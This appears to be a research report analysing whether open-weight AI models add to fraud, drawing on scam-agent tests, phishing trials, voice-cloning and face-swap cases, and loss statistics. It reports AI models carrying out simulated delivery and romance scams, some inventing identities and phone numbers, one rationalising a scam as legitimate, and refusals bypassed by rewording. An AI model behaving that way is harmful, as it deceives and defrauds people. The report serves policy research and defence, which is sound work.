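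| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | Closed | 0 | 29 | 90 (75%) | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open | 0 | 12 | 89 (74%) | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 0 | 41 | 78 (65%) | 0 |
| Muse Spark Open | Open (inferred) | 55 | 1 | 58 (48%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 7 | 88 | 25 (21%) | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are shares of all 120 conversations, including those where the model refused. In nearly all the remaining conversations, the guarded buyer walked away.

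Buyers paid in 76% of conversations with open models and 40% with closed ones, but the models within each group behaved very differently. GPT took payment more often than Qwen or Muse, and Claude Sonnet took it more often than Muse. Grok refused every time. Claude Opus rarely refused, but it usually let buyers pay on delivery, so they lost nothing in advance. Opus refused about as often as GPT and Sonnet, but its buyers paid far less often.

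At release, a model's openness does not determine how readily it refuses, but anyone who downloads Muse can later train the warnings out of it.

Open and closed models differed most clearly with the guarded buyer, whose 50 payments all went to open models, 46 of them to Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM. These three invented the identity the buyer asked for. Kimi made up a phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in every one. GPT, Sonnet and Opus instead agreed to payment on delivery in 85 of their 90 conversations with this buyer. But openness alone did not produce the lies, since the guarded buyer paid Nemotron only three times and Qwen once.

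Generating both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost at most $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. The cost per payment was half a cent or less for DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM, and 5.4 cents for GPT. Even 5.4 cents is only about 0.15% of the smaller fee of $35, so price gives this kind of fraudster almost no reason to prefer an open model.

All these prices are for hosted models. Squire accessed every model through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other companies' computers. A fraudster who wanted the privacy of running an open model themselves would have to buy or rent the hardware.

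### Why closed models stopped in one test but not the other

| | Romance test (Francis and colleagues) | Marketplace test (Squire) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Use dating, social and webmail services and email a request for a bank transfer | Persuade a buyer in one chat to pay a delivery fee |
| Size | 19 models, 10 runs each | 10 models, 120 conversations each |
| Victim | Synthetic profiles programmed to comply | The same model that played the seller |
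| Success | The agent sent the request | The buyer said it was sending money |
| All models | 21 of 190 (11%) | 737 of 1,200 (61%) |
| Open models | 21 | 544 of 720 (76%) |
| Closed models | 0 | 193 of 480 (40%) |

The difference is most likely due to how obvious the fraud was. Meeting someone on a dating site and then emailing them bank details for a transfer is hard to see as innocent. But honest sellers also charge for delivery. The furniture sale was a fraud because the furniture never arrived, and Squire's instructions did not mention that, so a model could take them as directions for a slightly pushy sale.

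Some models did reason their way to that interpretation. Sonnet recognised a possible scam in 105 conversations, and the buyer still paid in 65 of them. In one, it reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because it intended to deliver. Across all the models, buyers paid in 48% of conversations where the seller recognised the scam and carried on, and in 85% of those where its readable reasoning showed no such recognition. Nobody can tell how often GPT recognised the scam, because OpenAI encrypts its reasoning. In 40 extra conversations at a higher reasoning setting, GPT again took money from all the buyers except the guarded ones.

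Mai and colleagues found a similar pattern when their models acted as advisers. The models gave more help with innocent-looking questions than with openly criminal ones. This helps offenders, since a real offender would also describe the job as an ordinary sale.

The length of the task also matters, because a model can refuse or make a mistake at each step. If, for illustration, a model had a 10% chance of stopping at each step, it would complete three steps 73% of the time and twenty steps 12% of the time. Two models that are equally likely to refuse at each step could therefore have very different success rates if one had a longer task.

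The tools also differ, since the marketplace seller only had to write short messages while the romance agent had to operate several services in turn. Squire concludes that these models are limited by willingness, not capability. That fits a chat that ends after three or four turns, but the very small models in the romance test failed because they lacked the ability. The two studies also used different sets of models, which may explain part of the difference in results.

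### The loss from switching to a closed model

These results allow a rough estimate of u, the proportional fall in takings when fraudsters lose their open models and move to the next best option. If someone running the delivery scam with DeepSeek had to switch to GPT, the number of payments in Squire's simulation would fall from 104 to 90, so u is about 13%. The guarded buyer accounts for the whole fall, since the other three characters paid GPT in all 90 of their conversations and DeepSeek in 89.

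In the romance test, the closed models never asked for money. An offender who could use only those agents, exactly as the researchers set them up, would therefore lose all takings from the scam, and u would be 100%.

The 13% may be too low because Squire's test had no bans, while a closed provider can notice a run of identical furniture sales and ban the account. OpenAI could also train a later version of GPT to refuse this scam.

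The 100% figure is almost certainly too high. The romance test included no jailbreaks or adjustments for particular models, so it shows what closed models do when nobody tries to get past a refusal. Offenders can also run the accounts and ask for the money themselves, while a closed model writes or translates messages that look harmless on their own. Francis and colleagues did not test this.

Nor would a restriction on future releases cause either loss at present, because the open models that succeeded in these tests are already public.

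### Simulated victims

Francis and colleagues programmed the targets to comply so that they could watch the agents carry out the whole scam. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent can finish one, but it leaves out persuading the target, which is presumably where most attempts fail. Their 11% is the share of runs in which an agent completed its task with a willing target, not an estimate of how many people would pay.

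Squire's buyers could refuse to pay, but their instructions largely determined when they would. The cautious buyer, for example, was told to pay if the seller took the worry seriously and offered any one of several reassurances. The seller's instructions included one of these, the split payment, so it is not surprising that this buyer paid in 92% of the conversations in which the seller went ahead. The buyers' instructions also mentioned a simulation, which may have made them more cooperative.

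Because each model played both parts, a high payment rate can mean a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. In 35 conversations, Muse as the buyer reasoned that a warning from Muse as the seller might be an attempt to hijack its instructions, and in some of these it ignored the warning. Kimi's success with the guarded buyer is also hard to interpret, because the buyer who accepted an invented phone number was Kimi too. Squire proposes using one fixed model as the buyer for every seller but has not yet done so. The refusal counts are more reliable than the payment rates because they depend less on the buyer. Grok, for example, gave 110 of its 120 refusals in its first message.

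Squire also found signs that the model suspected a test in 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, mostly from Opus and Kimi. In several cases, Opus noticed that a payment address used a domain reserved for examples. The models that suspected a test were mostly those that did not go along with the scam, so Opus might be somewhat less careful with a real offender than the table suggests.

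Both tests also leave out many of the steps in a real scam. Squire's sellers did not need to create a marketplace account, get a listing past moderators or move any money. The romance test had no bank checks on transfers and no money mules to receive them.

Real targets comply less readily than simulated ones. OpenAI examined an operation that used its models for romance-baiting, in which the offender builds an online relationship with the victim and then steers them into a fake investment. Many of the operation's attempts failed. Some targets called it a scam or told the scammer to leave them alone, and some of the scammers' social media posts got no response. In a week-long experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, however, participants complied more often with an AI agent's requests than with those of human operators (46% compared with 18%).

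## Phishing experiments and the economics of choosing victims

The romance and marketplace tests used simulated victims, but phishing researchers have sent AI-written messages to real people. A phishing message tries to get its recipient to open a link or attachment, or to hand over passwords or card details. The researchers used links to a harmless page and counted who clicked. AI emails tailored to the recipient drew more clicks than ordinary phishing, and open models wrote them in the largest trial. But a click alone earns the offender nothing, and the labour needed afterwards largely determines which people are worth deceiving.

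### Hazell's unsent emails

*Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023), an early and much-cited paper, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write personalised emails to more than 600 British Members of Parliament, drawing on details from their Wikipedia pages. Hazell did not send the emails. Each cost less than a cent to write with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with more advanced models. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and needed only a few hours. He also tried an open model built on Meta's LLaMA. On a superficial look, its emails were about as good as GPT-3.5's but more erratic, and worse than GPT-4's.

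Writing a message is not the same as compromising a target, but Hazell's argument is mainly about the number of attempts. An attacker who spends hours researching each target has time to tailor messages only to the richest or most powerful people. If a tailored message costs a cent, ordinary people become worth targeting too, so n rises in the net-return formula even if p stays the same.

This reply works only if the effort of writing messages kept attackers from contacting more people. Writing did not limit mass phishing, because attackers could already resend a copied template with almost no effort, but it probably did limit tailored phishing.

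### Click rates among students, pensioners and university staff

In an early trial, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested phishing emails on 112 participants. Emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, a method for making phishing credible and relevant, got clicks from 69–79% of recipients, compared with 30–44% for emails that GPT wrote alone and 19–28% for generic phishing.

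Later in 2024, AI-written phishing emails seemed to have caught up with those written by human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people in and around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. GPT-4o researched each person online and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email. 54% of recipients clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for an ordinary phishing email. Both models are closed. The team also experimented with Meta's open Llama 3.1 but sent none of its emails.

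Claude matched the experts in a trial with only about 25 people in each group. The margin of error on the difference was nearly 30 percentage points, so either side could have had a large advantage that the trial missed. The comparison also favoured Claude somewhat, since it tailored each email while the experts wrote a single email for their whole group. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an organisation-wide trial, found broadly similar results for human and AI authors when the emails seemed to come from inside the organisation. Of its 684 AI-written emails, 87 got a click and 35 led the recipient to enter data, so more than half of those who clicked entered none.

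*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked at least once. The 91 emails written by Meta's models got eight clicks, the 83 by xAI's Grok got three, and the 22 by Claude got one. DeepSeek's 40 emails and GPT's 33 got none.

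Meta and DeepSeek have published weights for their models in the study's safety test. If emails from the two companies' models count as open-model emails, about 6% of open-model emails and about 3% of closed-model emails got clicks. There were only 12 clicks in total, so chance could easily explain the difference. The study had no human-written emails for comparison. Its volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. One man who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

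### Open models and 7,700 university employees

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on open models. The researchers worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, which already ran phishing exercises for its staff, and sent emails to all 7,741 employees. For people with public information online, open models on the researchers' own hardware summarised the search results for the person's email address and wrote a tailored message. Versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Phi each did part of this work. A senior researcher wrote tailored emails to another 100 people, spending at most seven minutes on each. Everyone else received a generic email, either from a human-written template or written by GPT-4o.

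| Trial | People | Author of the AI emails | Clicked AI email | Clicked human tailored email | Clicked generic phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails* | 112 | GPT (closed) | 30–44% | 69–79% | 19–28% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 54% | 54% | 12% |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 | Five companies' models (open and closed) | 11% clicked at least one | Not tested | Not tested |
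| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | Llama, DeepSeek and Phi (open) | 10% | 24% | 4% |

The click rates are not comparable between rows because the recipients, warnings and emails differed. The Braunschweig staff had received training material a week before the first emails arrived, and Czybik and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound.

Their main finding, that tailoring nearly triples the click rate, needs a correction because everyone who got a tailored email had some public information online, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. Among the 600 people with public information who got generic emails, the click rate was about 6%. Compared with that group, tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. People with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3% of the tailored emails, against more than 12% for other recipients, apparently because the models paraphrased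 detailed profiles into vaguer messages.

The human-written emails had more than twice the click rate of the open models' emails, but each click cost far more. Each email took seven minutes to write and 24% were clicked, so each click took about 29 minutes of work, which costs about $2.60 at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. The open models' emails cost less than 3 cents each, or about 29 cents per click. This supports Hazell's reply to the objection, since a fraudster using the models gets fewer clicks per email but can send many more emails for the same money.

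The university's commercial spam filter and threat-management system flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the researchers tested. Kapoor and colleagues had criticised Hazell for ignoring such filters, but this one missed both human-written and machine-written emails.

### The missing comparison between open and closed models

None of these trials sent comparable tailored emails from open and closed models to groups large enough to detect a difference. Indirect evidence suggests that closed models write slightly better ones. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had AI judges rate emails built from social media posts. The judges counted 92% of GPT's emails as personalised, 87% of Claude's and 75% of LLaMA's, compared with 9% of real phishing emails. Czybik and colleagues also got better profiles from ChatGPT in a small trial with volunteers, but they used local models because their imagined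 attacker wanted secrecy and the university required privacy.

An offender who lost access to open models would therefore probably not get fewer clicks, as long as a closed model agreed to write the email, and many did. In Heiding and Lermen's safety test, Claude and GPT-5 refused most often, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each complied at least 70% of the time with at least one type of request, as did the open models. Heiding and colleagues got past most refusals by slightly rewording the request.

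For text alone, the fall in takings when offenders move to the next best option (u) looks close to zero. The exceptions are bans and logs, which none of the trials tested.

### From clicks to money

Heiding and colleagues then estimated profits. They assumed that a successful phish earns $136, and they used the rates at which legitimate advertising turns clicks into sales because they had no reliable figure for how many phishing clicks lead to money. Using the median rate of 2.35% and Russian wages, they estimated that fully automated phishing would earn about $95 an hour more than an ordinary job, while emails written by human experts would earn $2 an hour less than that job. They acknowledge that the model leaves out the time needed to turn a click into revenue.

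In the model, an automated email takes one minute of human attention. If each click also required ten minutes of work, a hypothetical figure, the average email would take about 6.4 minutes, because just over half of recipients click. The fraudster's advantage over an ordinary job would then shrink from $95 an hour to about $10. Automating the email therefore helps much less if people still do the later steps by hand.

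### Why a scammer might prefer an implausible story

Herley (2012) argues in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that emails about a stranded African fortune remained so obviously suspicious because this helps scammers avoid false positives, meaning people who reply, take up the scammer's time and never pay. A ridiculous story puts off anyone who would become suspicious later, so the few who still answer are unusually likely to pay.

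In a simplified form, let d be the share of people who reply that will eventually pay, G the amount the scammer keeps from each payer, and c the cost of corresponding with each person who replies. Answering a group is profitable when

d × G > c, or d > c / G

When the cost of attacking each target, c, is high, scammers do better to target groups with many willing victims. Herley shows that as victims become rarer in the population, the fraction of them a scammer can profitably attack drops sharply.

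His argument implies that a more convincing AI-written email can lose the scammer money if humans still do the follow-up, because it attracts more replies from people who will back out.

The theory has little evidence behind it. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps most Nigerian emails come from beginners with few resources who copy a cheap format and rarely earn anything, while a few scammers do better with other stories. If so, fluent text would directly help weak scammers. The point about follow-up costs holds either way, since a scammer who pays for labour has to consider how many conversations lead nowhere.

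### Which targets automation makes profitable

Suppose a scammer can send one of three stories to the same million people. Each victim sends £1,000, of which the scammer keeps £600. Following up a reply takes a worker four hours at £3 an hour, or £12. Software does the same job for £1.20, in line with the 90% saving that Francis and colleagues estimated for romance scams. The other figures are invented.

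| Story | People who reply | People who pay | Scammer keeps | Profit, workers reply (£12) | Profit, software replies (£1.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd fortune | 200 | 10 (5%) | £6,000 | £3,600 | £5,760 |
| Plausible investment | 5,000 | 25 (0.5%) | £15,000 | −£45,000 | £9,000 |
| Friendly greeting | 20,000 | 20 (0.1%) | £12,000 | −£228,000 | −£12,000 |

With human workers, answering a group is worthwhile only if at least 2% of its members pay (12 ÷ 600), so only the absurd story makes money. With software, the threshold falls to 0.2%. People who would reply to a plausible investment become profitable targets, so the scammer switches to them. The number of victims rises from 10 to 25, although no one is more gullible than before. People who answer a friendly greeting would become profitable only if the cost fell below 60p per reply.

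The effect of restricting release depends on whether a closed model could do the same work at a similar price. Suppose bans and refusals raise the cost per reply from £1.20 to £1.50 when the scammer moves to a closed model. The scammer would still choose the plausible story, which earns £7,500 compared with £5,700 for the absurd one. The scammer's profit falls by £1,500, but victims lose as much as before. Above about £1.88 per reply, the absurd story earns more, and switching to it cuts victims' payments by 60%, from £25,000 to £10,000. A restriction could therefore leave victims' losses unchanged until the added cost crosses a threshold, then reduce them sharply.

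The example assumes that software can replace the worker entirely. There is some evidence that models can sustain such a correspondence. In *Send to which account?* (2025), a language model posed as a potential victim and replied to real scammers, and the exchanges lasted 12.2 turns and 10.9 days on average. However, scammers want the conversation to continue, unlike a wary target, so the week-long trust experiment mentioned earlier is closer to the offender's task.

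### How much malicious email AI writes

Open models can account for no more than the share of real attacks that use AI. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda examined malicious and unsolicited emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They trained detectors to recognise AI-written text, then estimated how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing by testing them on emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, almost all of which people must have written. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025 but only 14% of business email compromise attacks, in which the offender poses as a senior colleague or other trusted contact to obtain a payment.

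AI-written emails had fewer errors and more formal language than human-written ones, but were no more urgent in tone. Barracuda concludes that attackers mostly use AI to polish their English and produce variants of the same message, and that their tactics have hardly changed.

Other estimates differ widely. According to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026), the security company Hoxhunt put the AI-generated share of phishing emails reported to it at below 5% for the first eleven months of 2025, 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. Hoxhunt looked for traces such as explanatory comments in an email's code, emojis that highlight an action, and overly polished wording. This method misses careful offenders, and a single popular phishing kit could produce a jump like December's. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last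 year* (2026) reports a higher figure, 83%, which the security company Kaseya took from other industry research. These studies cover different emails and define AI use differently, so their figures do not form a trend.

A rising AI share also does not mean that there is more phishing. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) counted 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, barely more than the 3.76 million in 2024. It counted 1.07 million in the second quarter of 2026, somewhat fewer than in the same quarter of 2025. APWG counts phishing websites, and one site can serve any number of emails, so its figures could miss a large increase in messages. Still, they show no sign that easily generated text has greatly increased the number of separate attacks.

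None of these methods can separate open models from closed ones. A detector learns how machine-written text differs from human text, and different models leave similar marks. Users also train open models on the output of closed ones. Czybik and colleagues, for instance, improved their Phi model with sample emails from GPT-4o, so its style comes partly from each. When an offender only asks a model to tidy a draft, the text carries even fewer marks. *Malla* (2024), a study of language-model services sold to criminals, tried to match real phishing emails to the output of those services and could not attribute any. The paper lists its small number of prompts and limited public data as limitations, so the result is better evidence of how difficult attribution is than of how often criminals used the services.

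The 14% figure is still a rough ceiling. If AI-written business email compromise earned as much per email as the rest, fraudsters using any AI model took about 14% of the income from this crime in April 2025. The share earned with open models (a in the formula D = a × u) was smaller by an unknown amount. The detectors may have missed lightly edited text, and the AI-written share has probably grown since.

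### The steps of a business email compromise

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, set out business email compromise as a script of seven steps:

- Steps 1 to 4 are preparation, in which the offender finds a victim with authority over money and chooses whom to impersonate and on what pretext.
- In step 5 the offender writes the message.
- In step 6 the message reaches the victim.
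- In step 7 the victim releases the payment, which the offender quickly launders.

AI can automate the first five steps, which used to be so slow that offenders concentrated on larger businesses. The Talos analyst who wrote the script belongs to a small community sports club whose treasurer received such a request. The sum was modest and the reason plausible, but the slightly wrong tone made the treasurer suspicious. Talos says such scams are "for everyone now" and expects the same effect as in the worked example, where less preparation work makes many small targets worth attacking.

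A language model contributes little to the last two steps. Delivery requires sending accounts and domains that email providers have not yet blocked. Talos considers it the most effective place to disrupt the crime, since a sudden burst of mail from one source is noticeable whatever the text says. Czybik and colleagues reached a similar view after their filter test, in which judging the language failed but the campaign's repeated sender names would have exposed it. Payment depends on the victim's procedures and the bank's checks, and laundering depends on money mules. A better email may persuade the treasurer, but the company may still require a second person to confirm the payment by phone.

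Talos also suggests that AI companies could look for users who repeatedly research organisations and then write payment requests. An offender who runs an open model locally avoids that check.

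## Cloned voices and swapped faces

Open models could matter more for fraud that uses sound and video than for fraud that uses text. A fraudster who loses a writing model can use another one or write the message himself, but hardly anyone can imitate a stranger's voice or face without software, so losing a cloning tool should hinder him more. However, paid services also offer voice cloning and face swapping, often with weak checks, and the authorities have so far recorded few frauds that involve synthetic voices or faces.

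### What the tools do

Voice-cloning software uses a sample of someone's speech to produce a recording of that voice reading a given text. In VibeVoice, a speech model that Microsoft published in August 2025, one component converts the sample into a compact numerical description of the voice. A language model processes this description together with the text, and another component turns the result into sound. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings of up to 90 minutes with up to four speakers. A fraudster needs a much shorter recording, and the voice sample can be short too. Speechify, a commercial service, clones a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of audio, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Speechify's Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2026).

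Live face-swapping replaces a person's face on camera during a video call, so an impostor can talk and react as someone else. In 404 Media's *HELLO BOSS*, a reporter describes a Microsoft Teams call in which he saw his own face on another man's body. The swap remained convincing when the man pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin. The man was using a gaming laptop and a commercial program called Haotian AI.

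People can download voice-cloning and face-swapping tools for free or pay for a finished product. Speech models that are free to download include VibeVoice and the earlier MaskGCT and CosyVoice 2, and programmers have published free face-swapping code. Companies such as ElevenLabs and Speechify sell voice cloning to the public through websites, while Haotian sells face-swapping to scammers.

### Where they enter a fraud

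These tools mainly help with two steps of the crime script, taking on a false identity and persuading the victim. In 2023 the Philadelphia lawyer Gary Schildhorn told a US Senate panel about a tearful call from someone who sounded like his son and said he was in jail after a car accident involving a pregnant woman. A man posing as the son's lawyer then asked for a wire transfer, but the real son phoned before Schildhorn could send it. Such scams are older than voice cloning, as Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) points out in its account of the case, and a sobbing stranger on a bad line could sometimes pass for a grandson without it.

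A cloned voice also takes more preparation, because the caller must find a recording of one particular person and the phone number of a relative who would pay. As an invented example, suppose a caller using the old script dials 100 numbers a day and one person in 200 pays, which makes one victim every two days. If preparing a clone takes half an hour per family, the caller can reach only 16 families in an eight-hour day. To match the old script, one family in 32 would have to pay, which is more than six times the old success rate. The extra work makes sense for a rich target, or if software does the research, as GPT-4o did in the phishing trial by Heiding and colleagues.

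In romance fraud, live face-swapping lets a scammer appear on video as the person they claim to be when the victim asks to see them. 404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here* describes a Skype call in which a man with a greying beard compliments an elderly woman, who laughs. Software generated the man's appearance. The article also reports that scammers were already fooling the identity verification systems that lenders and banks use to check that applicants are who they claim to be.

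In an early case, Hong Kong police arrested nine people in August 2023 on suspicion of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to take out online loans. The loans totaled HK$200,000, about US$26,000, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024.

Fooling identity checks could help fraudsters more than a better story would. If face-swaps reliably passed a bank's checks, fraudsters could open accounts under stolen identities and would need fewer money mules. The Hong Kong case shows that face-swaps got past some lenders' checks, but it is weak evidence that they would get past a bank's.

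### The withdrawal of VibeVoice

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 and took down the speech-generating code eleven days later. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the page that had offered the code, says the company found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It does not specify those uses or give fraud as the reason. Peng and colleagues had warned in their technical report that people could misuse the model for impersonation and fraud, and recommended it only for research.

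In an earlier version of the notice, Microsoft (2025) said it would keep the page disabled until it was confident that "out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could not have met that condition, because users had already copied the code and the weights. The current notice omits the condition.

Copies stayed online after the withdrawal. In August 2026 a third party's page, VibeVoice, still offered the larger of the two original versions, which has 7 billion parameters. Another user's page, *VibeVoice*, is a duplicate of someone else's re-upload of that version. Microsoft still distributed the weights of the smaller version, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on its own Hugging Face page, *VibeVoice*, which showed about 35,000 recent downloads. The withdrawal therefore removed the official code and one official set of weights. This made them slightly harder to get, since users had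 to look for copies elsewhere.

Microsoft published no figures on misuse, and no one appears to have measured whether the withdrawal affected fraud. Crime statistics could hardly show an effect, because the model stayed available afterward and there was no period without it to compare.

Even a complete recall of VibeVoice would probably have done little to hinder fraudsters, because other open models already copied voices about as well. Peng and colleagues tested the smaller VibeVoice on about 1,000 short English samples and used software to score how closely the output resembled the original speaker. VibeVoice scored 0.689 and MaskGCT, from 2024, scored 0.714. On about 2,000 Chinese samples, both MaskGCT and CosyVoice 2 scored slightly higher than VibeVoice. VibeVoice's strength was long conversation, where 24 listeners gave its larger version an average rating of 3.76, against 3.40 for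 a model from ElevenLabs, but a fraudster faking an emergency call doesn't need to generate a long, natural-sounding conversation.

VibeVoice adds little beyond what MaskGCT offered, but successive releases have given anyone a free voice-cloning tool. This is an example of the compounding small increases that Tse and colleagues describe.

Microsoft handled its next speech release differently, withholding the ability to clone voices. In December 2025 it published the weights of a smaller model that starts speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text, fast enough for a live conversation. It supplied only ready-made voices, partly "to mitigate deepfake risks", and asked users who wanted a different voice to contact its team. This is a sensible restriction, because an impostor on a live call needs both speed and the right voice. It would still fail if someone worked out how to add new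 voices, and it doesn't bind other developers.

### Consent checks at six companies

Microsoft and OpenAI were also holding back other voice tools for fear of misuse, Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* reported in March 2025. Other companies were selling voice cloning to anyone with an email address.

That month the US non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of six of them. IT Brew (2025) explains that the testers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. In Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, the organisation concludes that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami describes the checks company by company:

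| Company | Check that the speaker consents | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | User ticks a box | No real barrier |
| Speechify | User ticks a box | No real barrier |
| PlayHT | User ticks a box | No real barrier |
| Lovo | User ticks a box | No real barrier |
| Resemble AI | Speaker records audio in real time | Testers played a recording from a computer |
| Descript | Speaker records a set consent statement | Somewhat effective, but a clone from another service can fake the statement |

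Thomas Claburn reported in *The Register* that four of the companies, including Descript, asked only for a name and an email address to open an account. That gives investigators little to trace. Consumer Reports wants companies to collect payment card details so that they can trace fraudulent audio to a customer, according to JikGuard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds* (2025). That would raise the risk for offenders, although some have stolen cards. Investigators would also still need a recording of the call to match against the company's logs, and few people record a call from someone they believe to be a relative.

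At least one company seems to have changed little since. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, published a complaint accusing Speechify of still relying on little more than a tick-box and of letting a single user clone dozens of voices. These are an opponent's allegations, but they match what Consumer Reports found 16 months earlier.

Losing open models would probably have reduced a scammer's takings by a proportion (u) close to zero in 2025 if he wanted a recorded voice, because he could have got much the same result from any of the four services with a tick-box.

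Stricter checks at every company would change that only if no free model could defeat them. A fraudster could use an open cloning model to fake the victim reading Descript's consent statement, then clone the voice with Descript, though he would have little reason to bother if the open model was good enough. Withholding open models likewise achieves little while ticking a box is enough to clone a stranger's voice on a company's service. The Consumer Reports assessment's author accepted, in Claburn's article, that open-source cloning software complicates the case for regulating companies.

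### Face-swaps as a product for scammers

Unlike these companies, Haotian AI deliberately sells to criminals. It claims in a Telegram advertisement to have hundreds of programmers and dozens of servers, and it charges $1,200 to $9,900, according to *Haotian AI*, a fraud analyst's article from Frank on Fraud.

404 Media obtained a copy of Haotian in 2026 and investigated the business. beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, which summarises the findings, reports that Haotian has earned its creators more than $4 million. At the prices above, that is about 400 to 3,300 sales. The investigation linked Haotian to Chinese money-laundering networks and to suppliers of Southeast Asian scam compounds. It also found that the program probably builds on open-source face-swapping tools, so customers are mostly paying for technical support.

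This finding supports both sides of the argument about open models. Without the free code, Haotian would have had to develop or license other code, so open releases probably helped to create the product. But its customers pay thousands of dollars for something they could in principle assemble for free. Their obstacle was the skill and time needed to make the software work during a call, and Haotian removed it.

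Police can also disrupt a business like this more easily than a downloadable model, because it has customers, payment accounts and a sales channel that they can investigate or close. If they shut the business down, buyers without technical skill would lose their support, at least until another vendor appeared. Withholding the next open face-swapping model would affect these buyers much less, because Haotian already has working software.

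### The Arup video call

The best-known loss to a fake video call involved Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received an email that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, inviting him to a group video call about confidential transactions. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), police said that everyone else on the call was an impersonation, and that the scammers had used video and audio of the real people from YouTube.

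The employee had been suspicious, but after the call he sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers, Fortune (2024) reported when Arup's name became public that May. The money went to five local bank accounts.

According to the Hong Kong government's reply in June 2024, the conference was a recording. The fake executive gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by text message. The victim never had a conversation with him, so the fraudsters didn't need a live face-swap and could take as long as they liked to prepare the video.

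Police did not name the software in these accounts. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reports that Arup told the *Financial Times* only that "fake voices and images were used". The software could have been open or closed, so the case is not evidence that open models cause large losses, though people often cite it in arguments about deepfakes generally.

The video probably did matter. Emails and text messages in an executive's name are ordinary business email compromise, and this employee seems to have doubted the email until he saw familiar faces. Without the tool they used, the fraudsters might have stolen almost nothing if they had no other way to fake the video, or just as much if they could have switched to another tool.

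A similar case followed in May 2024, when someone posing as a chief financial officer spent nearly 30 minutes on a video call with an employee of a trading company and obtained almost HK$4 million. Police again believed that the fraudster had played altered public footage. They advised the public to ask callers to turn their heads and to watch for distortions. That should expose a recording, but 404 Media's test two years later suggests that a good live face-swap might pass. The police also advised checking payment requests by phone, which is more reliable now because it does not depend on spotting a fake. Schildhorn was also saved by a phone call, from his real son.

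### Synthetic media in recorded fraud

Hong Kong police have counted frauds involving deepfakes separately since 2023. By the end of May 2024 they had recorded three: the loan fraud, Arup and the trading company. The Arup case accounted for about 98% of the money involved. A Hong Kong Government reply in December 2024 describes a case against a syndicate that involved more than HK$360 million and 27 arrests. Police had also found 21 fake videos of officials and celebrities online, but had received no report of anyone losing money as a direct result.

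The number of recorded cases has not grown since. From January to May 2026 police recorded 11,565 technology crimes with losses of HK$2.07 billion, and none was a deepfake-related scam, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). The true number is probably not zero, since a vendor sells live face-swaps to scammers in the region. Police can count only the deepfakes that a victim or investigator recognises. They also keep no figures on the use of AI in blackmail because, according to the Hong Kong Government, they treat AI as one of the tools an offender may use.

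American figures are larger, but small compared with total losses. In its internet crime report, the FBI (2026) put 2025 losses to "distress" calls, in which a cloned voice imitates a loved one, at just over $5 million. The Consumer Federation of America's complaint cites the $3.5 billion that Americans reported losing to impersonation scams that year, but that total covers every kind of impostor.

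Businesses reported losing $3.05 billion to business email compromise, of which $30 million, or about 1%, involved AI. The $30 million includes AI-written emails as well as cloned voices. Even if all of these frauds had used a cloned voice from an open model and would have failed without it, keeping open models from every fraudster would have prevented only about 1% of the losses.

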